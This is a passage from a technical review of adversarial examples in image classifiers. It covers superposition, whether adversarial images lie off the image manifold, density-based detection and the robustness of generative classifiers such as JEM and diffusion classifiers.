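Part of the 0.89 correlation comes from there being only two dimensions. Ten directions spaced evenly around a circle have an average overlap of 0.61, the same value as in the table. With that arrangement, even a push in a random direction that favoured the target over the source would give an average correlation of roughly 0.6. The measured correlation is well above this, so the attacks do follow the geometry.

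With ten dimensions, the ten classes can spread out evenly, with an overlap of −1/9 between every pair. The average size of the overlap is then 0.11, close to the measured 0.12. In a perfectly even arrangement, moving from one class towards another doesn't change the other eight logits, so there is almost nothing for the profile to predict. The low correlation is therefore expected if the last layer has very little harmful interference.

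Yet the network with ten dimensions is no safer than the narrowest one. Its accuracy under attack is 13.8 per cent, against 11.5 per cent for the narrowest. As a share of the images each network classified correctly before the attack, that is about 15 per cent against 20. Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to show that vulnerability isn't just a result of low capacity, since accuracy on blurred and noisy images rose with the width of the layer while accuracy under attack stayed low. But removing nearly all the interference from the last layer also did almost nothing for robustness, so the widest network's vulnerability must have another source.

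A strong penalty on large weights can also crowd the classes together, as a narrow layer does. In transformers with the full 384 dimensions, strengthening this penalty reduced the number of dimensions the representation effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. The correlation of 0.14 came with a penalty of 0.1, the strength Stevinson and colleagues used in their main experiments, so last-layer interference is probably a minor factor unless the penalty is unusually strong.

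They claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear classifier of 3s and 7s shows that it isn't necessary. The classifier was easy to fool even though it had only one direction, and so no second feature that could interfere.

Interference could still matter in the earlier layers of wide networks, where the features have no labels. In a preliminary test, Stevinson and colleagues took images that their attack had succeeded on and passed a CLIP image network's activations through sparse autoencoders, one layer at a time. Accuracy on the attacked images rose from zero to 1 or 2 per cent at three of the four layers tested, and to 11 per cent at the last. So most of the attack's effect survives when the network can use only features that the autoencoders learned from ordinary activations. This counts against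 the idea that attacks work mainly through directions that natural images never use. It doesn't show that the features interfere, because an attack on features at right angles would survive in the same way.

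## Whether adversarial images lie outside the distribution of natural images

If no camera would produce an adversarial image, a network's response to it may reveal little about how the network handles real photographs. The four explanations disagree about whether a camera would produce such images.

If adversarial examples exist because training leaves unnatural images unconstrained, perturbations should mostly follow directions in which photographs don't vary, and an attack restricted to natural images should find little more than ordinary mistakes. The linear argument doesn't predict whether perturbations follow those directions, because a classifier's weights can also point in directions in which photographs do vary. The theorems about high dimension imply errors among natural images, similar to those that Gilmer and colleagues found on the surfaces of their concentric spheres.

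Perturbations should consist of patterns also found in photographs if they are predictive features, or contain small amounts of many familiar features if interference is the cause. In either case, the resulting image could still be atypical, like a photograph of a dog with faint traces of a cat or of a hundred other things. Evidence that adversarial images are atypical would therefore not rule out either account.

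### Manifold, density and camera noise

*Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018) notes that a classifier's decision boundaries cross the image manifold and continue into the space around it. A photograph may be far from any boundary along the manifold but close to one just off it, so the smallest change that alters its predicted label may move it off the manifold.

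The manifold is a surface with no thickness, so almost any change to an image moves it off the manifold. Suppose a camera adds noise with a standard deviation of two brightness steps out of 255. Over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photograph, the noise has an L2 norm of about 0.43, which is larger than many adversarial perturbations. Kindermans and Staats (2022) point out in *When adversarial examples are excusable* that lenses and compression also alter images, which makes it very hard to say whether a given photograph is on the manifold.

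Density has a related problem. *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution* (2019) notes that the gradient of $\log p(x)$ in pixel space is undefined if the data lie on a lower-dimensional surface. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) adds that comparing densities defined on spaces of different dimensions is meaningless, like comparing kilograms per metre with kilograms per square metre.

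Noise gives the surface some thickness and makes the density well defined. If the surface is locally flat and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction, a perturbation of length $r$ at right angles to the surface lowers the log density by about

$$\frac{r^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

With $r = 0.3$ and noise of two brightness steps, the log density drops by about 730. Noise alone makes it vary with a standard deviation of only about 39, so the perturbed image is clearly atypical. With noise of ten steps, the drop is about 29, which is within the normal variation. Whether the same perturbation falls outside the distribution can therefore depend on how noisy the camera is.

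In this calculation, the direction of the perturbation doesn't matter as long as it is perpendicular to the surface. Random noise of the same length lowers the density just as much but rarely changes the label, so low density alone can't explain the error. Even a drop of 730 would be hard to detect without comparing the image to the unperturbed original, because Guth and colleagues found far larger differences between ordinary photographs.

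### Attacks that stay on the surface

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) avoided part of this difficulty with FONTS, a synthetic dataset of 28-by-28-pixel images showing the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. The program that draws the letters defines the manifold exactly. For handwritten characters, clothing and faces, Stutz and colleagues approximated the manifold of each class with a network that turns a short list of numbers, the latent code, into an image.

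They first attacked ordinary networks with projected gradient descent, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.3. For each successful attack on FONTS, they looked for the nearest image that the program could draw with the same letter and font. This was almost always the original image, so the perturbation had left the manifold at nearly a right angle. They got a similar result for handwritten characters, using the flat surface through each image's 50 nearest neighbours.

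These measurements can't distinguish an attack from random noise. With the letter and font fixed, the FONTS surface has six dimensions in a space of 784, so a random perturbation would also have about 99.6 per cent of its length at right angles to it. For a surface through 50 neighbours, the figure is about 97 per cent.

The second experiment is more informative. Instead of changing pixels, the attack changes the latent code $z$:

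$$\max_{\zeta} L\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta)),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\zeta\|_\infty \le \eta$$

Here $\mathrm{dec}$ is the program or network that draws the image, $f$ is the classifier, $L$ is its loss and $\eta$ is 0.3. Every image the attack tries is on the exact or approximate manifold. These on-manifold adversarial examples were much harder to find, and they changed visible features, such as the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover.

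Stutz and colleagues trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images. As test error fell, on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, but the success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed. The attacks were allowed large perturbations, so if ordinary attacks nearly always succeeded, a modest improvement in robustness would not show up in their success rate. But on faces, the average perturbation size led to the same conclusion. More data therefore seems to reduce vulnerability to on-manifold attacks but not to ordinary ones, which favours the view that ordinary training leaves the network unconstrained off the manifold.

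Training with on-manifold adversarial examples also improved accuracy on FONTS, especially with few training images. The improvement was smaller on datasets whose manifold was harder to approximate. Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are simply generalization errors. That is a fair definition, but on the spheres almost every point was close to such an error, even when the test error was too small to measure.

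### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, propose a reason the boundary is so close to photographs in directions perpendicular to the image manifold. They argue that training has two phases. In the fast "clinging" phase, the boundary moves close to the whole manifold. In the slower "dimpling" phase, it bends slightly to pass below the images of one class and above those of the other. They compare the boundary to a metal sheet shaped around the images by many small hammer blows.

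Suppose the network's output rises by 20 for each unit of height above the manifold, and a positive output means "cat". The boundary then has to pass only 0.25 units below a cat photograph to give it an output of 5, and 0.25 units above a picture of guacamole to give it an output of −5. A steeper slope allows shallower dimples, which are easier to fit around neighbouring images with different labels. It also lets an attacker change the label with a very small perturbation.

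The model also explains why perturbations look like noise rather than like the target class. They point at right angles to the natural changes that would turn one class into the other. Shamir and colleagues note that the choice of norm also affects how perturbations look. An L-infinity attack typically changes every pixel by about the same amount, including the background, whereas L2 perturbations tend to follow the outline of the object.

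They could watch both phases directly when the data lay on a line in two dimensions or a plane in three. For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, they could measure only the average distance from test images to the boundary. This distance fell in the first few epochs and then fluctuated. The result fits the model, but any account in which training makes a network fragile would predict a similar fall. The average distance also doesn't show whether the boundary runs parallel to the manifold.

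### Do networks prefer perpendicular directions?

To test the model on real images, Shamir and colleagues approximated the manifold with autoencoders, which compress an image into a short code and rebuild it. Slightly changing each number in an image's code shows which directions run along the manifold near that image. They divided the length of an L2 adversarial perturbation by the length of its part along the manifold. For a random vector in $n$ dimensions and a manifold of $k$ dimensions, this ratio is about $\sqrt{n/k}$. A higher ratio means that the perturbation is closer to perpendicular to the manifold than a random vector would be.

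| Images | Dimensions of surface and pixel space | Ratio for a random vector | Measured ratio | Share of the attack's effect from the part along the surface | Distance needed if the attack stays on the surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 of 784 | 7.0 | 3.68 | 8% | 3.64 times as far |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 of 3,072 | 4.89 | 5.59 | 4% | 6.23 times as far |
| ImageNet | 3,584 of 150,528 | 6.48 | 5.5 | 2% | 5.70 times as far |

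The CIFAR-10 network was the only one whose adversarial perturbations were more perpendicular to the surface than expected by chance, and the difference was slight. On MNIST, the part of the perturbation along the surface was almost twice as long as expected by chance. Shamir and colleagues suggest that this is because a linear classifier can separate MNIST's classes well.

The last two columns add little evidence because they mostly follow from the measured ratio, $R$. If the network is nearly linear over such short distances, the best L2 perturbation follows its gradient. The part along the surface then contributes $1/R^2$ of the effect, or about 7, 3 and 3 per cent, and an attack confined to the surface must go $R$ times as far. Both predictions are close to the measurements. The experiments therefore confirm that perturbations are mostly perpendicular to the surface, but this is true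 of almost any direction in pixel space.

The approximate surfaces are also crude. The average distance between a CIFAR-10 photograph and its reconstruction was 7.88, about 26 times the length of a typical adversarial perturbation. The paper's mean squared error implies a much smaller distance, about 0.55, but even that is nearly twice the perturbation's length. The measurements use only the surface's directions, not its position, but those directions could differ at the photograph itself.

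The pictures are more suggestive than the ratios. In one example, the part of the perturbation along the surface starts to open the loops of an 8, turning it into a 2. In another, it turns the grass around an aeroplane blue when the target class is "ship". An autoencoder's directions make almost any change look smooth, but that doesn't explain why these changes fit the target class. The gradient of an ordinary network therefore seems to contain some recognisable evidence about the class, hidden under a much larger part perpendicular to the surface.

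### A geometric reading of the relabelling experiment

Shamir and colleagues also use their model to explain why a network can learn from perturbed images with the wrong labels. Suppose the first network's boundary passes a distance $\epsilon$ below the cat images and $\epsilon$ above the guacamole images, with "cat" on the upper side. The attack moves the cat images down by $2\epsilon$ and labels them "guacamole", and moves the guacamole images up by $2\epsilon$ and labels them "cat". A new network's boundary first runs close to these shifted images, then bends back by $\epsilon$ to fit the labels. This puts it almost where the first boundary was, so the new network classifies clean images correctly.

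However, training on the shifted images doesn't guarantee this result. A flat boundary at height zero would also separate them perfectly, since everything labelled "cat" is above it and everything labelled "guacamole" is below. The clean photographs would then lie exactly on the boundary, and the new network would do no better than chance on them. The explanation works only if the second boundary follows the shifted surface, and the experiments on real images don't test whether it does.

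Published criticism of the model itself is hard to find, but some earlier results count against a purely geometric reading. Nakkiran constructed perturbations that also push photographs across the first network's boundary, yet a new network trained on the perturbed photographs learned almost nothing useful about clean ones. Supporters of the model would have to explain why a new network can learn from perturbations in some perpendicular directions but not in others. Shamir and colleagues call transfer between networks the main open problem, and hope that the common shape of the image manifold will help to explain it.

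According to one of its NeurIPS reviewers, *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) found that a small set of directions accounts for most of a network's accuracy, and that attacks exploit the same directions. This would be surprising if attacks worked mainly through directions in which photographs don't vary. Shamir and colleagues regard their model as compatible with the predictive-features account, and associate directions perpendicular to the image manifold with non-robust features. But a direction in which photographs don't vary can't help to predict their labels, so the two accounts can be combined only if photographs vary at least slightly in the perpendicular directions.

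### Squiggles

Kindermans and Staats built a family of datasets, Squiggles, for which both the manifold and the correct label are known. Each 60-by-60-pixel image shows a curve, and the task is to tell whether the curve crosses itself. A program draws the curve from a latent code and computes the label from the curve's coordinates. An attacker can therefore change the code and check whether the correct label has changed too, which was not possible with the manifolds of Stutz and colleagues.

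They trained a ResNet-34 on 66 million images of the main version, which uses 1,200 latent numbers:

| Test | Ordinary training | Trained with Gaussian pixel noise |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 98.75% | not given |
| Most harmful attack on the latent code | 94.8% | not given |
| Pixel attack, L2 limit 0.15 | 12.86% | 92.84% |

About half of the ordinary mistakes were on curves very close to the true boundary between the classes, although only 6 per cent of all images were that close. Errors from the latent attack also tended to be on difficult curves, while the pixel attack worked on both easy and difficult ones.

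This is the best evidence that a network can be nearly correct on the whole manifold and still fail just outside it, but the same may not hold for photographs. A limit of 0.15 allows an average change of about 0.6 brightness steps per pixel, which is less than the noise of many cameras. The curves have no sensor noise, so almost any change of that size moves them off the manifold. They also contain no deliberately added faint patterns that predict the label, so the experiment is a weak test of whether such patterns matter.

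It is only loosely true that training with noise inflates the manifold until it includes the attacked images, as Kindermans and Staats describe it. Their noise has a typical norm of 4.8, with a spread of about 0.06, so the training images are almost never as close to a clean image as an attacked image at a distance of 0.15. Attacked images have a high density in the inflated distribution but are atypical of it. The network's robustness to them shows that it can generalise from noisier images.

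Attacks on the noise-trained network still did much more damage than Gaussian noise of the same size, although Kindermans and Staats consider both equally likely under the inflated distribution. These attacks appeared to change meaningful parts of the curve, but most of their effect came from the component off the original manifold. A perturbation can therefore make sense to people and still be mostly off-manifold.

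### Detecting adversarial images by their density

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, measured the density of adversarial photographs with a PixelCNN, a network that predicts each pixel value from the ones before it. Multiplying the predicted probabilities gives an estimate of $p(x)$ for the whole image. To test an image, they counted how many of the $N$ training images scored no higher than it did. If that number is $T$, the p-value is

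$$p = \frac{T+1}{N+1}$$

With 50,000 training images, a picture that scores at least as high as only 499 of them gets a p-value of about 0.01.

All the attacks tested lowered the scores of CIFAR-10 photographs when changes were limited to eight brightness steps. The drop was clearest for the attacks that made larger changes. Random noise also lowered the scores but did not harm the classifier's accuracy as much, as one would expect if density depends mainly on an image's distance from the surface. The test is also one-sided, so it would accept a flat grey picture, which is atypical because it is too probable.

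Song and colleagues then "purified" each image before classifying it, by searching for a more probable image nearby. They reported that on CIFAR-10 this raised accuracy from 32 to 70 per cent under the strongest attack they tried. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) presented an attack that took the purification into account and cut accuracy to 9 per cent. Adding purification to an adversarially trained network did not make it more robust.

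The failure of this defence shows that a small move towards more probable images doesn't reliably restore the correct label. It doesn't show that ordinary adversarial images have normal density. The purification was only approximate, so even the images that defeated it could have low density.

Attackers can also design images to evade detectors, so Malinin and Gales count an attack as successful only if it both changes the label and escapes detection. An attack designed without regard to density will usually lower it, because moving an image in most directions in pixel space does. Low density scores therefore partly reflect how researchers search for adversarial examples.

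### Diffusion models as attackers and as judges

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, let an attacker search among more realistic images. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for having people judge such attacks, describes one that maps a photograph onto a low-dimensional surface inside a diffusion model and moves along that surface until the classifier fails. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) compares several methods and finds that this attack replaces large parts of a picture's content, while others preserve both content and layout. An image with new content may fool a classifier without being close to the original, or the original label may no longer be correct for it.

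A classifier can still mislabel an image that has passed through a diffusion model. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) adds noise to a photograph, removes it with a diffusion model in one step, and adjusts the noise so that the classifier mislabels the result. The aim is to produce images that people can't tell from the original, although adjusting the noise in larger steps produces heavily distorted ones. Because one-step denoising is approximate, such images may still be slightly unnatural.

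*Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) argues that the part of a perturbation perpendicular to the data manifold exploits faults of a single network, and that attacks transfer better to other networks without it. This would fit a mixture of causes, with predictive patterns near the manifold that different networks share and bugs further away that are specific to one network. But the method suppresses the perpendicular part by resizing images or reducing their number of brightness levels, which also removes fine detail that real photographs contain. Better transfer therefore doesn't show that the remaining perturbation is on the manifold.

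Diffusion models could also replace the PixelCNN as a measure of density. *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models* (2025) derives a bound in which the density falls quickly as an input moves off the manifold. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) uses a diffusion model to test whether individual images are typical, and reports large gains in separating photographs from house numbers and artificial images. Neither result concerns adversarial examples, and nobody seems to have published a test in 2025 or 2026 that scores adversarial photographs by their likelihood under a diffusion model.

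### What would settle the matter

A useful test would estimate the density of three versions of each photograph: the original, an adversarial version, and one with random noise as large as the adversarial change. Comparing versions of the same photograph controls for the large differences in density between photographs. If the adversarial and noisy versions have equally low density, leaving the distribution can't explain why only the adversarial one fools the network.

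The noise level should also vary, because it determines how thick the manifold is. *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (2026) extends the density estimates of Guth and colleagues to noise that is stronger in some directions than in others. This would make it possible to match the noise in real cameras more closely.

Synthetic images could separate the causes. One could add realistic sensor noise and a faint pattern that predicts the label to Squiggles, then measure how much of each attack uses the pattern and how much uses directions in which the images don't vary. Kindermans and Staats suggest controlling non-robust features in this way. *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* (Koulakis and Seibold, 2026) builds controlled image manifolds for studying how well models fit them. Researchers could use such manifolds to test whether a density model recovers a known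 surface before anyone relies on its scores for photographs.

For real photographs, the most direct experiment would be an attack that must keep each image as typical as the original under a density model, with people checking that the correct label hasn't changed. The attack would exploit any errors in the density model, so researchers would also have to check that the images are typical under a second, separately trained model. If small perturbations still succeeded on most photographs, the unconstrained space around the manifold couldn't be the main cause. If they failed even with a stronger search, that would be evidence against the predictive-features view.

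## Whether generative training removes the problem

If networks respond strangely because discriminative training ignores how probable an image is, classifiers that model the images themselves should be better at resisting small perturbations, refusing to label nonsense images, or ignoring shortcuts such as the background behind a bird. Generative classifiers have made some progress on all three, but the evidence is strongest for shortcuts. Replacing fixed labels with captions isn't enough, since CLIP was trained on captions and still confidently matches noise to them.

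### Why a model of the images isn't enough

Bayes' rule compares only the classes it is given, so a generative classifier can assign nearly all the probability to one class even when the picture is extremely unlikely under every class. Suppose cats and dogs are equally common, and a picture has a probability of $10^{-900}$ under the cat model and $10^{-905}$ under the dog model. The classifier then gives "cat" a probability of 99.999 per cent. To reject the picture, it needs a separate test on $p(x)$ or a third class for "anything else". If that third class were as common as the other two and gave the picture a probability of $10^{-890}$, the probability of "cat" would fall to about one in ten billion.

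A correct model of the images doesn't guarantee resistance to small perturbations either. Linear discriminant analysis, a generative classifier, fits a normal distribution to each class, with the same covariance for every class. No classifier is more accurate on the Gaussian data that Ilyas and colleagues use to explain non-robust features, yet it is as fragile as the most accurate classifier in their account. In the two-direction example from that discussion, the perturbation of length 0.033 moves the image to the boundary, 3.3 standard deviations from its class average and further out than 99.6 per cent of the class. A test that rejects low-density images could flag it, but would also reject a few genuine images.

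### Redrawing the digit

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, built a generative classifier that works by "analysis by synthesis". For each digit, they trained a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to draw images from a short code. To classify an image, the model searches for the code with which each of the ten networks best redraws it. Leaving out constants, the score for class $y$ is

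$$\ell_y(x) = \max_z\left[-\frac{\|G_y(z) - x\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2} - D(z)\right]$$

where $G_y(z)$ is the drawing, $\sigma$ sets how much a mismatch costs, and $D(z)$ is a penalty for unusual codes.

These scores can only change gradually. Suppose the image is a distance $a$ from the best drawing of the correct digit and $d$ from the best drawing of any other. A perturbation of length $\epsilon$ can increase $a$ by at most $\epsilon$ and reduce $d$ by at most $\epsilon$. Ignoring the penalty, the label can't change unless $\epsilon$ is at least $(d - a)/2$. With the penalty included, the same argument gives a lower bound on the L2 length of any perturbation that changes the label. This bound averages 0.69 on MNIST, provided the search finds the best drawings.

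The table shows the median size of the smallest perturbation that any of the attacks found. "Rounded" means the model first turns every pixel fully black or white.

| Model | Clean accuracy | L2 norm | L-infinity norm | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 1.1 | 0.08 | 9 |
| Ordinary network, rounded | 98.5% | 0.9 | 0.34 | 11 |
| Adversarially trained network | 98.8% | 1.4 | 0.34 | 4 |
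| Analysis by synthesis | 99.0% | 2.3 | 0.23 | 22 |
| Analysis by synthesis, rounded | 99.0% | 1.3 | 0.44 | 36 |

The generative model is clearly harder to fool by L2 distance and by the number of pixels changed, and its adversarial examples often look like something between two digits. It does worse on the L-infinity norm. At a limit of 0.3, the version that doesn't round pixels to black or white classified 8 per cent of digits correctly, against 88 per cent for the adversarially trained network. Rounding raises the L-infinity figure, but it also does so for an ordinary network, because most MNIST pixels are already nearly black or white. The search over codes also keeps an attacker from getting the model's exact gradients. Schott and colleagues tried to compensate by using estimated gradients, attacks that need no gradients, and an attack designed for their model.

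To deal with nonsense images, they added an offset $\eta$ to Bayes' rule:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\alpha \ell_y(x)} + \eta}{\sum_c \left(e^{\alpha \ell_c(x)} + \eta\right)}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a fitted scale. When every class fits the image badly, $\eta$ dominates and each digit gets a confidence of about 10 per cent. They set $\eta$ so that the median confidence on clean digits was 90 per cent, which puts the winning class's term at about 80 times $\eta$ if the other classes' terms are negligible. If the winning term is a hundred times smaller, confidence can't exceed 17 per cent.

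Schott and colleagues then started from noise and adjusted it until a model assigned 90 per cent probability to a chosen digit. Unrecognisable images reached this level on the ordinary and adversarially trained networks, but not on the generative model. The offset did not help ordinary networks, because it works only when a model's scores fall as inputs move away from the data, as they do in the generative model and in RBF networks.

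On CIFAR-10, a preliminary version was only 54 per cent accurate. One likely reason is that the label is a tiny part of what a generative model has to learn. Guth and colleagues estimate that specifying one small greyscale photograph takes about 17,000 bits, while naming one of 1,000 classes takes 10, so a model can fit images well and still make little use of the label.

### A density hidden in the logits

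Adding the same function of the image to all of a classifier's logits changes neither its probabilities nor its loss. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, used this freedom to make the logits describe images as well as labels:

$$p_\theta(x, y) = \frac{\exp(z_y(x))}{Z}, \qquad p_\theta(x) = \frac{\sum_k \exp(z_k(x))}{Z}$$

$Z$ is an unknown constant that makes the probabilities add up to one over all images and labels. Dividing the first expression by the second gives the usual softmax. They called the result a joint energy-based model, or JEM, and trained it to maximise $\log p_\theta(y \mid x) + \log p_\theta(x)$. The first term is ordinary cross-entropy. Writing $s(x)$ for $\log \sum_k \exp(z_k(x))$, the gradient of the second is

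$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x) = \nabla_\theta\, s(x) - \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta\, s(x')\right]$$

Training therefore raises $s$ on photographs and lowers it on samples from the model. The sampler starts from static or an earlier sample and takes 20 noisy steps that tend to increase $s$. Unlike ordinary training, this penalises high scores away from the photographs, at least on inputs the sampler reaches.

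JEM was 92.9 per cent accurate on CIFAR-10, against 93.6 per cent for the same architecture with ordinary training, though JEM's training often diverged and had to be restarted. JEM seemed much more robust than an ordinary network, especially when a few sampling steps first moved the input towards a more probable image. Grathwohl and colleagues attacked it using gradients computed through those steps, and found that attacks without gradients did worse, which they took as evidence that the gradients weren't misleading.

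*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack, retested JEM. Robust accuracy fell from a reported 47.6 per cent to 9.92 per cent with ten sampling steps, and from 19.8 per cent to 6.36 per cent with none. Most of the apparent robustness was due to weak attacks in the original evaluation.

### Unfamiliar images with high likelihood

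A model can reject nonsense by testing $p(x)$ only to the extent that its densities separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Grathwohl and colleagues compared several CIFAR-10 models using the AUROC, the probability that a random CIFAR-10 photograph scores higher than a random image from another set. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Glow is a generative model that turns an image into a random code by reversible steps, so the image's density can be computed exactly.

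| Score | Model | House numbers | Static | One flat colour | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\log p(x)$ | Glow, with labels | 0.07 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.51 |
| $\log p(x)$ | JEM | 0.67 | 1.0 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Top label probability | Ordinary network | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Top label probability | Glow, with labels | 0.64 | 0.0 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Top label probability | JEM | 0.89 | 0.41 | 0.84 | 0.87 |

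The results in the static column agree with the calculation for cats and dogs. Glow's density separated static from photographs perfectly, but when Glow was used as a classifier, its confidence was higher on static than on photographs in nearly every comparison. JEM's density also distinguished static from photographs, but its label probabilities failed to.

Grathwohl and colleagues also adjusted noise until each network was more than 90 per cent confident that the image was a car. The ordinary network's images still looked like unstructured noise, while JEM's contained recognisable parts of cars. They concluded that JEM does not confidently classify nonsense, but its AUROC of 0.41 suggests that it was often as confident about plain static as about a photograph.

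A density test has the opposite weakness, in that it rejects static easily but accepts images that are too simple. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), an earlier paper by Nalisnick and colleagues, concluded that likelihoods alone cannot identify images from a model's training set or images like them. For Glow models that change volume equally everywhere, they showed that images of house numbers would get higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 photographs whatever the weights. The models seemed to capture low-level image statistics but little about what the images showed.

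A Gaussian model shows how this can happen. Let it have 3,072 independent pixel values with standard deviation $\sigma$, and give it images with the same average but less contrast, varying by only $0.8\sigma$. Their log density is higher by

$$\frac{3072 \times (1 - 0.8^2)}{2} \approx 553$$

on average, a factor of about $10^{240}$, whatever the images show. JEM reduces the problem without removing it, since house numbers still outscored photographs in a third of comparisons. Among JEM's own samples, the most probable ones of each class had a centred object on a white background.

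### Classifying by denoising error

Diffusion models gave generative classifiers much better image models to work with. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, use an existing method that adds random noise $\epsilon$ to the image and asks the network to predict the noise, once for each possible label:

$$\log p(x \mid y) \approx -\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\left[\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t, y) - \epsilon\|_2^2\right] + \text{constant}, \qquad x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

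Here $\bar\alpha_t$ sets the noise level, and $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, y)$ is the network's prediction given the label $y$. The method chooses the label with the lowest average error. If the error is 0.210 with "cat" and 0.214 with "dog", it chooses "cat". It would also choose "cat" if the errors were 0.910 and 0.914, so it always assigns a label, even to a nonsense image.

A classifier can be accurate even if its underlying image model is poor. Li, Kumar and Pathak point out that one can mix every class's distribution with the same unrelated distribution, for example giving the original a weight of 1 per cent and the unrelated one 99 per cent. This adds the same amount to every class's probability for an image, so the ranking of classes stays the same. But nearly all the samples now come from the unrelated distribution. One of their own models reached 90 per cent accuracy at a stage of training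 when the pictures it generated still had obvious defects.

Several papers claim that diffusion classifiers resist adversarial perturbations. Li, Kumar and Pathak cite *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2023), by Huanran Chen and colleagues, as one that found an improvement. *Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* (2024) turns Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, into a classifier and reports very high robustness without adversarial training. It claims that further training the classifier with correct labels gives state-of-the-art results on CIFAR-10, including under AutoAttack.

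JEM's history is a reason for caution, and using likelihoods can also make the gradient too small for an attacker to compute. If the log-likelihoods of two classes differ by 200, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is proportional to about $e^{-200}$, or $10^{-87}$. The smallest positive number in standard 32-bit arithmetic is about $10^{-45}$, so the computed gradient is zero.

Ordinary classifiers can have the same fault. One CIFAR-10 network in the AutoAttack paper had a clean accuracy of 81.30 per cent. It kept 79.67 per cent under an attack on the cross-entropy loss but only 40.22 under the full set of four attacks. AutoAttack avoids this problem with a second loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits:

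$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

where $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Diffusion classifiers still pose a second problem, because their answer depends on random noise and many passes through a large network. A convincing attack has to average over the noise and follow the gradient through all those passes, which is expensive.

A mathematical guarantee of robustness doesn't depend on how strong the tested attack was. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (Chen, Inouye and Gao, 2025) cites a 2024 paper that reports substantially better guarantees of this kind for diffusion classifiers. Those guarantees hold only up to a stated perturbation size, so they don't support every robustness claim based on attacks.

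### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that usually occurs with the label but doesn't define it. In CelebA, a collection of face photographs, few blond people are men, so a network trained to recognise blond hair may rely partly on gender. Li, Kumar and Pathak compared generative classifiers with discriminative networks on five benchmarks. They used diffusion classifiers for the four image benchmarks and a generative language model for CivilComments, a set of online comments.

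The "shifted" columns give accuracy on the worst-performing group, on images from a new hospital (Camelyon), or on the worst region in a later period (FMoW). "Best discriminative" is the best result from ordinary training or any of three methods designed to counter shortcuts.

| Benchmark | Ordinary training, familiar data | Generative, familiar data | Ordinary training, shifted | Best discriminative, shifted | Generative, shifted |
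|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon (tissue slides) | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The generative classifier had the best shifted accuracy on all five datasets, but its lead on CelebA was only half a point, and its lead on CivilComments came with a loss of nearly 11 points on familiar data. All the classifiers in the table started from random weights, although the diffusion models worked on images compressed by a pretrained network. Replacing that network with a simple linear compression cut shifted accuracy on Waterbirds from 79.4 to 61.7 per cent, which was still far ahead of the discriminative networks. On Camelyon, the same change raised shifted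 accuracy to 93.8 per cent.

Li, Kumar and Pathak attribute the difference to the training losses. Once a discriminative network can label most training examples correctly from the background or the person's gender, its loss on them is nearly zero, so they do little to make it learn other features. A generative model has to account for the whole image, so those examples keep contributing to its training.

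One experiment shows that simply modelling the inputs isn't enough. On CivilComments, they trained the same kind of network in three ways. Fitting $p(y \mid x)$ alone gave 35.7 per cent on the worst group, adding a term for $p(x)$ gave 35.4, and fitting $p(x \mid y)$ gave 61.4. The result is striking because, apart from the fixed class frequencies $p(y)$, the last two objectives describe the same joint probability:

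$$p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$$

In the second version, the part that predicts the label can still use the shortcut, no matter how well the rest of the model describes the text. JEM splits its objective the same way, so its density term may not protect it from shortcuts either.

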